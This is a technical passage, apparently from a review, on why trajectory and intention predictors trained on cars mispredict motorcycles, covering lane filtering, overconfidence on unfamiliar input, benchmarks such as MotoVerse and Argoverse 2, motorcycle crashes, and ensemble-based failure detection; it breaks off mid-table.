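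*A Hybrid Microscopic Model for Multimodal Traffic* (Anagnostopoulos and Geroliminis, 2022) found this difference in drone recordings from central Athens, where motorcycles made up a quarter of the traffic. The study split each track where the steering changed direction and counted any sideways shift of more than a metre as a manoeuvre. On one three-lane road, cars and larger vehicles followed the marked lanes and occasionally changed between them. Motorcycles formed "virtual lanes" in the free space, which barely overlapped with the marked lanes. A rider who moves sideways on that road may be joining a lane that is not on any map, and may then stay in it.

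Filtering is also common in some places where most drivers keep to their lanes. *Motorcycle Lane-splitting and Safety in California* (Rice, Troszak and Erhardt, 2015) cites a survey of 709 Californian motorcyclists, 80% of whom said they ride between lanes on freeways at least sometimes.

A made-up formula illustrates the resulting error. Suppose a predictor estimates the probability of a lane change from $d$, the vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, and $v$, its sideways speed away from the centre in metres per second:

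$$P(\text{lane change}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,4 - 2d - 4v}}$$

A car that is 0.2 metres off-centre and drifting at 0.1 m/s gives an exponent of 4 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 3.2, and a probability of 0.04. A motorcycle moving out to filter might be 1.6 metres off-centre and moving sideways at 0.9 m/s. The exponent is then 4 − 3.2 − 3.6 = −2.8, and the probability is 0.94, although the rider will stay between the lanes.

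For a car, 0.94 would be a sensible answer. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, the line is 1.75 metres from the centre. Given the average vehicle widths from Chennai, a car at the motorcycle's offset extends almost 0.8 metres over the line, and its driver is very probably completing a lane change. The motorcycle extends only about 0.2 metres over. The formula gives both the same answer because it uses neither width nor vehicle type.

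At a sideways speed of 0.9 m/s, a car would reach the centre of the next lane in about two seconds. If the motorcycle settles on the line instead, the forecast for that moment is 1.75 metres off to the side. An automated car in the lane the motorcycle seems to be entering might brake for a merge that never happens, while one in the lane it seems to be leaving might move towards the line because the forecast shows that space as free. The second mistake is more dangerous because it closes the gap the rider is using.

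The error would also persist for as long as the motorcycle rides straight along the line, because the formula gives a 38% probability of a lane change when $d$ is 1.75 and $v$ is zero.

A sideways speed of 0.9 m/s is high compared with the two-wheeler readings from Chennai. Only a tenth of them exceeded 0.3 m/s towards one side of the road, though the traffic was barely moving. At 0.3 m/s and the same offset, the formula gives 0.60, which still favours the wrong manoeuvre but much less strongly.

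Sideways position can be ambiguous for cars too. *A Two-Level Stochastic Model for the Lateral Movement of Vehicles* (2024) reports measurements showing that, at low speed, cars in the left lane tend to sit further left and those in the centre lane further right, which opens a corridor for emergency vehicles. This suggests that a predictor with enough recordings of traffic jams could learn when an off-centre car is not changing lane, though it could not learn from those cars when a motorcycle is about to filter.

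A short following distance also means something different for a motorcycle than for a car. At 2.5 m/s, the median gap in the table is about 1.2 metres for two-wheelers and 3.0 metres for cars. Agrawal and colleagues counted only cases in which the follower held a nearly constant speed for at least three seconds, so the shorter gap was a normal following distance for many riders. A predictor trained on cars might take it as a sign that the rider is about to brake or pull out.

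### Limits learned from cars

Mozaffari and colleagues point out that vehicles are in some ways easier to predict than pedestrians, because inertia, traffic rules and the shape of the road limit their movement. Some predictors build these limits into an explicit motion model and others learn them from the range of movements in the training data, but in both cases the limits may not fit a motorcycle.

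Two cars of average width driving side by side, each centred in a 3.5-metre lane, leave a gap of 1.65 metres between them. No car can fit through that gap, so a predictor trained on cars has no examples of a vehicle driving through it. A two-wheeler of average width fits with about 45 centimetres to spare on each side.

Differences in acceleration are smaller, and their direction varies. Ramireddy, Ala and colleagues (2021), in *Acceleration and Deceleration Rates of Various Vehicle Categories at Signalized Intersections*, made repeated runs with several types of vehicle at 24 approaches to traffic lights in two Indian cities. Two-wheelers accelerated at 0.599 m/s² on average and cars at 0.485 m/s², but cars decelerated faster, at 0.624 m/s² against 0.554 m/s². The paper also cites earlier GPS measurements in which cars had the higher maximum acceleration: 2.87 m/s² for petrol cars, 2.23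 m/s² for diesel cars and 1.96 m/s² for two-wheelers. Developers therefore can't correct a car-based predictor just by assuming that motorcycles accelerate harder. A region with more large motorcycles might well produce different figures.

The difference in average acceleration matters less than predicting the wrong manoeuvre. Over five seconds from a standstill, it adds up to 1.4 metres, which is within the two-metre margin that many benchmarks allow. The error goes the other way for auto-rickshaws, which averaged only 0.427 m/s², so a predictor trained on cars would tend to place them too far ahead as they leave the lights.

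A motorcycle also turns differently from a car, because it leans. Muthukrishnan (2023), in *Multi-Modal Two-Wheeler Trajectory Prediction via Representation Learning*, notes that lean angle is closely related to sideways motion. Lean could therefore help a predictor anticipate a turn, but the usual track of positions, speeds and headings omits it. Muthukrishnan's data came from sensors on the motorcycle itself. An automated car would have to estimate the angle from its cameras or lidar, and its predictor would need examples to learn how the angle relates to turning.

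Rules about sensible driving can impose limits too. Hu, Sun and Tomizuka (2019), in *Generic Prediction Architecture Considering both Rational and Irrational Driving Behaviors*, argue that no dataset can cover every situation, so a purely learned predictor can easily fail in an unfamiliar one. They therefore combine a learned predictor with a model that assumes drivers plan their paths sensibly. The model gives each possible path a cost $C$, which depends on factors such as acceleration, distance to the other vehicle and deviation from the target lane. A path's probability is proportional to $e^{-C}$, so paths with a higher cost are less likely.

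This can remove unrealistic forecasts for cars, as Hu, Sun and Tomizuka demonstrate at a roundabout, but it could make the forecast worse for a filtering motorcycle. A path along the line between two lanes deviates from both the whole way, so the cost function may score a rider's normal behaviour as irrational. Its weights come from recorded driving. If all the recordings are of cars, the weights will reflect how much car drivers avoid leaving their lanes.

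### Behaviour without a manoeuvre class

The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines a manoeuvre as a short-term decision that serves a larger goal. Filtering fits this definition, but it is missing from the survey's examples and from most predictors' lists of manoeuvres.

Lists of behaviours designed for riders differ from those designed for cars. *MOTOR* (Paturkar, Gangisetty and Jawahar, 2026) labels 12 kinds of behaviour in recordings of 16 riders in dense Indian traffic. Six are conventional, such as turning, stopping and changing lane. The other six include overtaking, avoiding an obstruction and "weaving through traffic", defined as frequently switching between small gaps to move ahead.

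Adding a class does not guarantee that a model can recognise it. Some models trained on motorcycle riders often misclassified obstruction avoidance as a lane change or an overtake, since all three involve moving sideways. These models used video from the motorcycle and the rider's gaze, speed and lean angle. A predictor in a nearby car would have much less information.

Some behaviour is also hard to define as a class, so even a benchmark built around motorcycles can lack a label for a common way of riding. *MotoVerse* (Paturkar, Gangisetty and Jawahar, 2026), a benchmark for anticipating what a rider will do next, uses seven classes and leaves out weaving. A model must identify each manoeuvre from its first part, so every manoeuvre needs an identifiable start. Weaving has no such start, unlike a lane change. The benchmark also excludes segments that contain more than one manoeuvre. Yet 457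 of its 949 clips are marked as scenes in which road users, including the rider, often depart from the lane structure.

Automatic labelling can hide the gap. Deo and Trivedi's rule, for example, labels the seconds around every line crossing as a lane change. A motorcycle riding along the line might cross it every few seconds, and the rule would label the whole ride as a series of lane changes. Adding recordings of motorcycles to the training data would not fix the predictor if they were labelled by the same rule as cars.

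Overtaking causes a similar problem. A car normally has to leave its lane to pass the vehicle ahead. *Investigating Powered Two-Wheelers Overtaking Behavior in Urban Arterials*, which uses tracks from a road in Athens, has a separate category for overtakes that riders make "on the fly", without changing speed or lane. A predictor that expects a lane change before every overtake would miss these. A list of lane manoeuvres can therefore be incomplete even for a rider who stays in one lane.

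#### Matching a vehicle to the exits of an unseen junction

A partial solution is to take the predictor's options from the road instead of a fixed list. *Open-set Intersection Intention Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) does this for junctions, where "turn left" is ambiguous if two exits lie to the left. The predictor reads the exits and the lanes leading to them from a map. It compares the vehicle's position and heading with every exit and lane, scores each one, and applies a softmax to however many options the junction has.

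The predictor was trained on simulated vehicles at 77 junctions in Shanghai, then tested on 6,346 real tracks from 98 junctions. It predicted the correct exit 95.9% of the time overall, and 95.1% of the time at the 47 junctions not in the training data. These figures somewhat overstate its ability, because 80% of the real tracks went straight on. A simpler network that used the same kind of map measurements reached 93.7% overall, so describing the vehicle relative to the map probably accounts for much of the accuracy.

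This should help with a motorcycle's route, since riders and drivers leave a junction by the same exits. It helps less with the rider's position on the way there, because the options are still the exits and lanes on the map. Developers could add the strip between two lanes as another option. The network uses the same weights to score every lane, so it could score the strip without a change in design. However, the score would reflect how cars approach lanes. Li and colleagues tested the network at new junctions but did not test it on new types of road user.

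### How nearby drivers react

A wrong prediction for the motorcycle can also lead to wrong predictions for the vehicles around it. Mozaffari and colleagues stress that each vehicle's behaviour depends on its neighbours, which is why many predictors take the neighbours' tracks as input. A predictor trained on cars alone learns only how drivers react to other cars.

Drivers can react differently to a motorcycle than to a car that would reach them at the same time. *Drivers' gap acceptance and time to arrival judgements* (Schleinitz, Petzoldt and Gehlert, 2020) cites observations at junctions in which drivers accepted smaller gaps when turning or crossing in front of motorcycles than in front of cars. If a driver is waiting to turn across the path of an oncoming motorcycle, a predictor trained on cars may predict that the driver will keep waiting, because drivers in its training data usually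 waited when a car was that close. If the driver instead pulls out and the rider has to brake, the predictions for both vehicles are wrong.

Motorcycles can also change how drivers use their lanes. *Simulating the interaction of road users* (2016) compares a simulation of Venezuelan traffic with real data. It describes motorcycles as "corralling" motorists into their lanes: when motorcycles shared the lanes, motorists changed lane less often but accelerated and braked more. Traffic density affected motorists' average speed much more than the motorcycles did, which suggests that motorcycles change drivers' manoeuvres more than their speed.

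Other drivers may not react to a motorcycle because they have not noticed it. Rice and colleagues say drivers often start a lane change without checking for riders between the lanes, and that this seems to be the main risk of lane-splitting, though they call the evidence anecdotal. A predictor that assumes the driver and rider have seen each other could wrongly forecast that the driver will wait.

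The input format can add another error. Deo and Trivedi's network takes the tracks of six neighbours. In a similar design, a motorcycle between two lanes might take a car's place in the input. The predictor would then have no information about that car, even though the perception system had tracked it correctly.

### Why unfamiliar input need not lower confidence

Nothing in ordinary training makes a predictor spread its probabilities more evenly when the input is unfamiliar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of classifiers becomes almost completely confident on inputs far enough from anything in the training data.

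The theorem covers networks built from linear layers and ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the score for every class is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in the same region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak. It also requires that inputs can grow without limit.

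Under these conditions, take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a larger and larger number $\alpha$. The softmax probability of some class $k$ then approaches one:

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{r} e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

Here $f_r$ is the score for class $r$. Because there are only finitely many regions, the growing input eventually enters one that extends forever in that direction and stays there. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-rising score and the others keeps growing. Since the softmax depends on the differences between scores, the probability of that class approaches 100%.

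The lane-change formula behaves the same way, because it is equivalent to a softmax over two classes, with a score of $2d + 4v - 4$ for changing lane and zero for not changing. Doubling the motorcycle's offset and sideways speed raises the probability from 0.94 to 0.9999, whether or not any vehicle in the training data moved like that.

Two common remedies don't solve this problem. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a constant, which slows the rise in confidence but leaves the limit at one. A reject option withholds the classifier's prediction when its confidence is low, but here the confidence is high.

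Some classifiers do not have this problem. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance between the input and the training examples. When an input is far from all the examples, the scores approach zero and the network assigns the classes almost equal probabilities.

#### What the theorem does not prove about a motorcycle

The theorem applies to inputs extremely far from the training data, but a motorcycle's measurements may be close to those of cars, and its speed, heading and position in the lane all have physical limits. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images for a similar reason, because pixel values have a fixed range. The theorem also does not give a general distance at which confidence becomes high, or show that the favoured class is wrong.

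The theorem also does not apply to many intention predictors. Deo and Trivedi use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that processes a track one step at a time and keeps its internal values within fixed limits, so the scores calculated from those values can't grow forever. An LSTM may still be overconfident about a motorcycle, but the theorem does not prove that it will be.

A simpler explanation for the filtering motorcycle is that nearly every car 1.6 metres off-centre and moving outwards at 0.9 m/s may really be changing lane. The predictor would then be confident because it has plenty of evidence, all of it from cars, and recording more cars would only make it more confident. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty based on the same two measurements could also be low, because similar measurements are common in the training data.

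More detailed input could help distinguish a motorcycle from a car. A vehicle 0.74 metres wide, with a slow car close on either side, would be unlike anything in the training data even if its offset and sideways speed were ordinary. Whether the predictor's confidence falls depends on its design and training.

### When a motorcycle moves like a car

A predictor trained on cars may predict a motorcycle's movements correctly when traffic is flowing freely. Riders then have less reason to filter between lanes, and like drivers they follow bends, slow down behind other vehicles and change lanes to overtake.

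Rice and colleagues reproduce observations of 257 motorcyclists in Los Angeles rush-hour traffic in 2011. The share riding between lanes fell sharply as the traffic sped up:

| Traffic speed (mph) | Riders observed | Share riding between lanes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 21 | 90% |
| 11–20 | 68 | 81% |
| 21–30 | 44 | 70% |
| 31–40 | 34 | 59% |
| 41–50 | 35 | 20% |
| 51–60 | 28 | 11% |
| 61–70 | 27 | 11% |

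Above 50 mph, about one in ten riders rode between lanes. That figure comes from only 55 riders in one city, but it is consistent with the Californian survey, in which few motorcyclists said they split lanes in fast traffic.

The lane-change formula also gives sensible probabilities for riders who stay within a lane. A motorcyclist who rides steadily a metre from the centre gets a 12% chance of changing lane. One who is 1.2 metres from the centre and moving outwards at 0.9 m/s gets 88%, which is reasonable if the rider is heading for the next lane.

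Muthukrishnan's work gives some further support. An algorithm grouped similar movements in motorcycle data, recorded largely on rural roads in southern Germany, without any manoeuvre labels. Groups with large variations in movement corresponded to turns, merges and lane changes, while groups with small variations corresponded to riding straight. These broad categories also apply to cars, although the exact movements differ.

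The same predictor can therefore be right about a motorcycle on a clear motorway and wrong about it in a traffic jam. Its average accuracy depends on how much of each situation the test contains.

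## What tests show about unfamiliar and rare road users

Apparently no one has published a test in which an intention predictor was trained on traffic without motorcycles and then evaluated on motorcycles. The errors described so far are inferred from how the models work and how people ride. It is still unknown how often these errors happen, or how confident a predictor is when it makes them.

Argoverse 2 labels its motorcyclists, so a test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could train the same predictor twice, once with motorcyclists and once without, and compare the two versions on the same riders. They would have to score filtering between lanes separately from ordinary riding. The main obstacle is probably the small number of riders in the dataset.

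### Tests that leave out a type of road user

Two studies have left a type of road user out of training. Neither used motorcycles, and both tested trajectory predictors, not intention predictors.

The cleaner test used pedestrians and cyclists. In *Motion Style Transfer*, Kothari, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a predictor called Y-Net on pedestrians from every location in the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of overhead video. They then tested it on cyclists at one of those locations. The training data already covered the place and the recording method, so the main change was the type of road user.

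Y-Net uses 3.2 seconds of movement to forecast the next 4.8 seconds. For cyclists, which were missing from its training data, the closest of its 20 predicted end points was on average 58 pixels from the true one. Kothari and colleagues then trained the model further on cyclists. With only 30 examples, their best method cut the error by 28%, to about 42 pixels. At least 28% of the original error therefore came from the lack of cyclists in the training data rather than from cyclists being hard to predict.

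Before the further training, Y-Net forecast cyclists much as if they were pedestrians, with predicted destinations on the pavements. After 20 examples, it placed the destinations in the road lanes and further ahead. Forecasting a motorcycle as if it were a car would be the same kind of mistake.

In *Motion Inspired Unsupervised Perception and Prediction*, Najibi and colleagues (2022) split the road users in Waymo's perception dataset into two groups, with pedestrians and cyclists in one and vehicles in the other. They trained a predictor on each group separately and tested it on both groups. The predictor forecasts six possible paths over eight seconds, and the error is the distance between the road user's actual final position and the closest of the six predicted end points.

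Najibi and colleagues measured an average error of 5.93 metres when the training data contained only vehicles, and 22.31 metres when it contained only pedestrians and cyclists. They then added labels for the missing road users, which their software generated automatically by finding moving objects in the lidar data. This reduced the errors to 4.79 and 5.55 metres respectively.

Their explanation for the lopsided result is that a model can learn something about how pedestrians and cyclists move from slow vehicles, but can't learn about fast vehicles from pedestrians and cyclists. A motorcycle travels at car speeds, so a predictor trained on cars should avoid errors like the 22-metre one. The 5.93-metre figure is more relevant, but it is an average over every road user in the test, including vehicles, so the error for the missing group alone could be much larger. The experiment has no separate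 category for motorcycles and therefore doesn't measure the error for them.

The predictors forecast several paths for each road user, and both studies score only the one closest to the actual path. The results therefore don't show whether the predictors were confident in their wrong forecasts. Misplaced confidence is a large part of the problem with motorcycles.

Researchers sometimes apply a vehicle model to other road users. *Imagining The Road Ahead* (2021) describes a predictor trained on vehicles at 11 intersections, roundabouts and motorway ramps. The paper uses this model for all types of road user "for simplicity", but notes that a separate one for bicycles and pedestrians might do better.

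### MotoVerse

MotoVerse tests how well models predict what a motorcyclist intends to do next, using a forward-facing camera on that rider's motorcycle. An automated car would see the motorcycle from outside, so the scores don't transfer directly to the car's task.

Paturkar and colleagues selected 949 clips from more than 50 hours of riding in dense Indian traffic. The clips average 17 seconds, and each contains one of seven manoeuvres: going straight, turning left, turning right, changing lane to the left, changing lane to the right, slowing or stopping, and making a U-turn. The results don't cover weaving, which has no clear onset.

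The models receive the first 20%, 30% or 50% of a clip, or all of it. The team trained four video models on 566 of the clips. Another eight are vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text. The team gave these eight a one-line definition of each manoeuvre but did not train them on the clips, a setup called zero-shot. The 270 test clips come from four riders who do not appear in the training clips.

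A model that always answered "left turn" would be right 30.7% of the time. This table gives the accuracy of that baseline and of selected models, in per cent:

| Model | First 20% of clip | First 50% | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "left turn" | 30.7 | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| Best trained video model at each stage | 51.1 | 53.3 | 58.5 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, zero-shot | 21.9 | 40.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, zero-shot | 28.5 | 30.0 | 29.3 |
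| Qwen3-VL-2B, fine-tuned | 46.3 | 67.8 | 80.7 |
| UniDriveVLA, zero-shot | 22.2 | 33.7 | 39.6 |
| UniDriveVLA, fine-tuned | 50.4 | 76.3 | 85.9 |

Several zero-shot models gave the same one or two answers for most clips. InternVL2.5-1B answered "left turn" for at least 67% of the clips of each manoeuvre. InternVL2.5-4B and Qwen3-VL-2B answered "right turn" or "right lane change" more than 80% of the time, whatever the rider was doing. DriveLMM-o1 and Alpamayo-1.5-10B, which had both previously been trained on driving data, mostly chose "straight" and "U-turn" respectively.

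Paturkar and colleagues read the replies of the four general-purpose models and found that all were valid choices from the list. A planner therefore could not tell from the form of a reply that the model gives the same answer for nearly every clip. An intention predictor with a fixed list of manoeuvre classes has the same weakness.

Cosmos-Reason2-8B did better than the other zero-shot models, but mainly when it was given most of the clip. The manoeuvre has already happened by the end of a clip, so the model's 60.0% score mostly reflects recognising the manoeuvre rather than predicting it.

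#### Fine-tuning on riders

The team then fine-tuned two of the vision-language models, training them further on the MotoVerse clips. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original model fixed and trains a small set of added parameters, here 0.3% of the total. With half of each clip visible, Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 30.0% to 67.8% and UniDriveVLA from 33.7% to 76.3%. With only the first fifth visible, neither did better than the best video model. The gains from fine-tuning would therefore be much smaller for a car that has to react early.

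These two models have the same architecture and differ mainly in that UniDriveVLA had previous training on driving. After fine-tuning, UniDriveVLA scored 4 to 9 points higher than the other model. Driving data evidently helped, but it was not enough by itself, because UniDriveVLA scored barely above the "left turn" baseline before it had any examples from riders.

However, the gains don't measure how much worse a model predicts when a type of road user is missing from its training data. The original training data of such models very probably included pictures of motorcycles. Fine-tuning also taught them the view from a moving motorcycle and how common each manoeuvre is in the clips, and the experiment can't separate these effects from learning how people ride.

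The overall accuracy also hides poor results on lane changes, which matter a great deal to a car in the next lane. Paturkar and colleagues examined the errors of three models, the strongest trained video model and the strongest zero-shot model of each kind. Even with the whole clip, these models labelled between 46% and 85% of lane changes as "straight", and they often got the direction wrong in the rest. This is probably because a lane change looks like a small sideways shift from the rider's own camera. Lane changes might be easier to recognize from a nearby car, which would have a better view of the movement.

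People can do this task fairly well. Five volunteers who had not worked on the project averaged 79.0% on a sample of 50 test clips after seeing frames from the first half of each, with individual scores from 60% to 90%. The best trained video model scored 54.0% on the same clips. The fine-tuned UniDriveVLA scored 76.3%, but this is not directly comparable because it comes from the full test set, where the manoeuvres have different frequencies. The volunteers' results suggest that the first half of a clip usually contains enough information to tell what the rider is about to do.

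#### Forecasting the traffic around the rider

In MotoVerse's second task, which is closer to an automated car's, the model forecasts where nearby vehicles will appear in the camera image over the next 1.5 seconds. The benchmark has tracks for more than 31,000 nearby vehicles, including over 16,000 two-wheelers.

SGNet, the best of the trained models, was off by 52 pixels on average. Assuming that each vehicle stays at the same place in the image gave an error of 94 pixels, and most zero-shot models did only slightly better. Fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-VL-2B's error from 92 to 59 pixels and UniDriveVLA's from 95 to 60, but both were still less accurate than SGNet.

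Paturkar and colleagues break these errors down by riding conditions and by the manoeuvre of the rider carrying the camera, but they combine two-wheelers with cars, buses and trucks, so the results don't show whether two-wheelers were harder to forecast. Every method, including the one that assumes no movement, had its largest errors when the camera rider was turning left, which means much of the difficulty comes from the camera's motion.

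### Motorcyclists on Argoverse 2

A predictor trained on motorcyclists can forecast them about as accurately as cars, even when they are rare in its data. *QML for Argoverse 2 Motion Forecasting Challenge* (Su, Wang and Yang, 2022) describes a model that came third in that year's competition and reports a baseline version's errors for each type of road user. The first column of figures below gives the error, in metres, of the closest of six predicted paths after six seconds.

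| Type | Final error | Score with confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.63 | 1.29 |
| Motorcyclist | 1.23 | 1.90 |
| Vehicle | 1.45 | 2.13 |
| Bus | 1.46 | 2.15 |
| Cyclist | 1.80 | 2.47 |

The second score adds a penalty that depends on $p$, the probability the model gave to the closest path:

$$\text{score} = \text{final error} + (1 - p)^2$$

Subtracting one column from the other gives an average penalty of about 0.68 for both motorcyclists and vehicles. A model that gave all six paths equal probability would have a penalty of $(5/6)^2$, or about 0.69. By this measure, the baseline's probabilities were hardly more useful than equal ones, but they were no worse for motorcyclists than for vehicles.

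Su and colleagues suggest that cyclists and buses had larger errors because they behave differently and have too few training examples. Motorcyclists are also scarce in Argoverse 2, so scarcity alone can't explain the errors. A much simpler method from Wilson and colleagues, which looks for similar tracks in the training data, was also more accurate for motorcyclists than for vehicles, with an error of 5.07 metres for motorcyclists and 5.87 metres for vehicles. But that comparison included only 39 motorcyclists, and the results of Su and colleagues may also be based on a small number.

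An average can also hide difficult cases. Wilson and colleagues illustrate the dataset with two scenes of a motorcyclist weaving through traffic, but neither set of results separates such riders from those who keep to a lane. The model from Su and colleagues also receives the type label, so it could learn how motorcyclists differ from cars. Its low error shows that motorcyclists are predictable when the training data includes them, but not how well the model would have predicted them without that data.

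### Familiar vehicles on unfamiliar roads

Researchers more often test predictors on new datasets than on new types of road user. Feng and colleagues did this with vehicles only, so their results show how much accuracy a predictor can lose when the type stays the same. They used the score with the confidence penalty, where lower is better. This table gives their results for MTR (Motion Transformer), the largest of the three models they tested:

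| Trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

The model trained on Argoverse 2 scored more than twice as badly on Waymo's data as the model trained on Waymo. The two datasets differ in their roads, annotation and mix of manoeuvres, and Waymo's has about twice the share of turns.

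To reduce differences in how the data was recorded, Feng and colleagues also compared cities within one dataset, using a smaller model and 10,000 samples from each city. A model trained in Pittsburgh scored 2.4 there, 2.7 in Boston and 3.5 in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. A model trained in Singapore scored 2.1 there and 4.9 in Pittsburgh.

Suppose a developer moves a predictor trained on American cars to a city full of motorcycles, and its errors double. These results show that the new roads could cause the entire increase. The developer would have to check how the errors for cars changed in the same city before attributing any of it to the motorcycles.

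When trained only on nuScenes, MTR scored 2.58 on vehicles going straight and 8.13 on right U-turns (lower is better). Training on all three datasets improved the U-turn score to 2.98, but the straight score only to 2.31. U-turns are very rare in nuScenes, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that a predictor can do badly on an unusual manoeuvre even by a familiar type of vehicle.

#### When constant velocity does better

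On unfamiliar data, a learned predictor can do worse than simply assuming that every vehicle will keep its current speed and direction. *CAMNet* shows this with models trained on cars, buses and motorcycles from Argoverse 2, about 98% of them passenger cars. The test data came from position messages that vehicles in Modena, Italy, broadcast by radio.

The constant-velocity method had the lowest error after six seconds, at 16.1 metres. Without further training, an LSTM was off by 17.7 metres and the CAMNet network by 36.9. Even the closest of six paths from CAMNet was off by 19.1 metres. On Argoverse 2 itself, the LSTM's error had been lower than constant velocity's, at 5.2 metres against 6.0.

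Fine-tuning on the Modena data reduced the LSTM's error to 10.3 metres. CAMNet improved less, and its single-path predictions were still off by 31.7 metres, about twice the error from assuming constant velocity. CAMNet did better than constant velocity only when scored on the closest of its six paths, which was off by 14.6 metres.

This test changed the country, the source of the data, the speed of the traffic and much else, but it was not designed to change the vehicle type. Most Argoverse 2 scenes contain more than ten vehicles, while 98% of the Modena scenes contain one. CAMNet uses the movements of neighbouring vehicles, so the lack of neighbours probably made its predictions worse. The result is a reason to compare any learned predictor with a simple method on unfamiliar input, but it doesn't show how large the error would be for motorcycles.

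Assuming that a road user will keep a constant velocity does not always give better predictions than a learned model. Wilson and colleagues tested this assumption on Argoverse 2 road users chosen for their difficult movements. Its predictions were off by 17.4 metres, compared with 7.7 metres for a learned model that also predicted a single path.

### Situations held out of training

In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) varied the situations within one dataset. They took about 500,000 tracks from Waymo's motion data and used an algorithm to group the road users in two ways. The first grouping is based on a road user's own speed, lane and nearby road features, and the second on the traffic around it, such as whether another vehicle is closing in from the side.

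In one test, the training data contained every group but not certain pairings of them. Errors were 5.0% higher on the missing pairings than on familiar ones. In a harder test, at least one group in each tested pairing was absent from the training data. Errors were 14.7% higher, and the average error at the end of the forecast rose from 4.33 to 5.15 metres.

Part of any increase could arise because the held-out cases are harder. Stoler and colleagues checked this with a simple method that extrapolates current motion. It did about 20% worse on the held-out cases in both tests, so difficulty doesn't explain why the model did so much worse on absent groups than on new pairings. Changes to the model reduced the two increases to 2.8% and 11.5%, but most of the increase in the harder test remained.

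For a predictor trained on cars, a motorcycle riding in the middle of a lane may be like a new pairing, since the speed, the lane and the surrounding traffic are all familiar. Filtering, or riding between lines of slower traffic, is more like an absent group, because no car in the training data does it. If the comparison holds, filtering should cause larger errors than riding in the middle of a lane. This experiment held out driving situations rather than types of road user, so the 14.7% figure does not estimate how much larger those errors would be.

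### Crashes involving motorcycles

Crash reports could show whether wrong predictions injure riders, but public reports seldom include what the software predicted. Crashes involving driver assistance also need to be separated from those involving driverless cars, because only driver assistance relies on a person to watch the road and be ready to take over.

The best-known motorcycle cases involve driver-assistance systems. In July 2022, Teslas hit and killed motorcyclists from behind at night in Riverside, California, and Draper, Utah. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, sent special investigators to both because it suspected Tesla's Autopilot was in use. In April 2024, a Tesla using "Full Self-Driving" software, which still requires a supervising driver, killed a motorcyclist near Seattle. The driver told police he had been looking at his phone.

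In all three crashes the motorcycle was ahead of the car. The software might have failed to detect the motorcycle, misjudged its distance or braked too late. Any of these failures could happen without the software wrongly predicting what the rider intended.

A less serious crash in San Francisco in December 2017 is more relevant, because it involved lane filtering and a car that was driving itself. The car belonged to Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, and had a human operator on board. According to Cruise's report to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, the car had started to change lanes, abandoned the move because the gap was closing, and was returning to the centre of its lane. A motorcyclist who had just ridden between two lanes of traffic moved in beside it, touched its side and fell. The car was travelling at 12 mph and the motorcycle at about 17 mph.

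The report puts the rider at fault for passing when it was unsafe, and the rider later sued General Motors. The report does not include the car's prediction for the motorcycle, so outsiders can't tell whether the software detected the rider or, if it did, whether it predicted that the rider would stay between the lanes.

None of these accounts identifies intention prediction as a cause, but investigators can't rule it out without the software's predictions. They would need a log like the one the NTSB published for the Tempe crash, showing the label and predicted path the software assigned at each moment before impact.

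## Detecting that a prediction should not be trusted

A predictor trained only on cars can give a filtering motorcycle a 94% probability of changing lane. That probability doesn't show that motorcycles were missing from the training data, so a separate check is needed. Some checks calculate a score from the model's input, output or internal values at the same time as the prediction, but an unusual score doesn't prove that the prediction is wrong. Other checks compare the prediction with what the road user then does, which detects actual errors but only after the model has made them.

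Some detectors flag unfamiliar types of road user from camera or lidar data during perception, before the predictor runs. Checks on the predictor may still catch a motorcycle that perception has labelled "car". Researchers have mostly tested these checks on new cities, weather, road layouts and speeds, so their value for motorcycles has to be inferred.

### Scores calculated with the prediction

Researchers usually evaluate a score for detecting unfamiliar cases by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. Some studies instead use AUROC to measure how well a score separates wrong predictions from right ones, which is different because a model can be wrong in a familiar scene and right in an unfamiliar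 one.

#### Ensemble disagreement

An ensemble is a set of copies of one predictor, trained on the same data from different random starting values. The copies tend to agree where the data determines the answer and can differ widely where it doesn't.

Suppose two copies choose between "keep lane" and "change lane". If both answer 50/50, they agree that the outcome is uncertain. If one gives 90% to keeping lane and the other gives 90% to changing, the average is again 50/50, but the copies disagree. Entropy, the measure of spread introduced earlier for type labels, can tell the two cases apart. With $M$ copies, probabilities $p_m$ from copy $m$, and $H$ for entropy:

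$$\text{disagreement} = H\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)$$

The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.69 in both cases. When both copies predict 50/50, each copy's entropy is also 0.69 and the disagreement is zero, which suggests aleatoric uncertainty. When their predictions conflict, each copy's entropy is 0.33 and the disagreement is 0.37, which suggests epistemic uncertainty.

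Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, trained five copies of a predictor on recordings from one Chinese intersection with traffic lights. The predictor chooses among going straight, turning left, turning right and stopping. They then tested it at two other intersections:

| Test location | Average top probability | Entropy of averaged answer | Disagreement |
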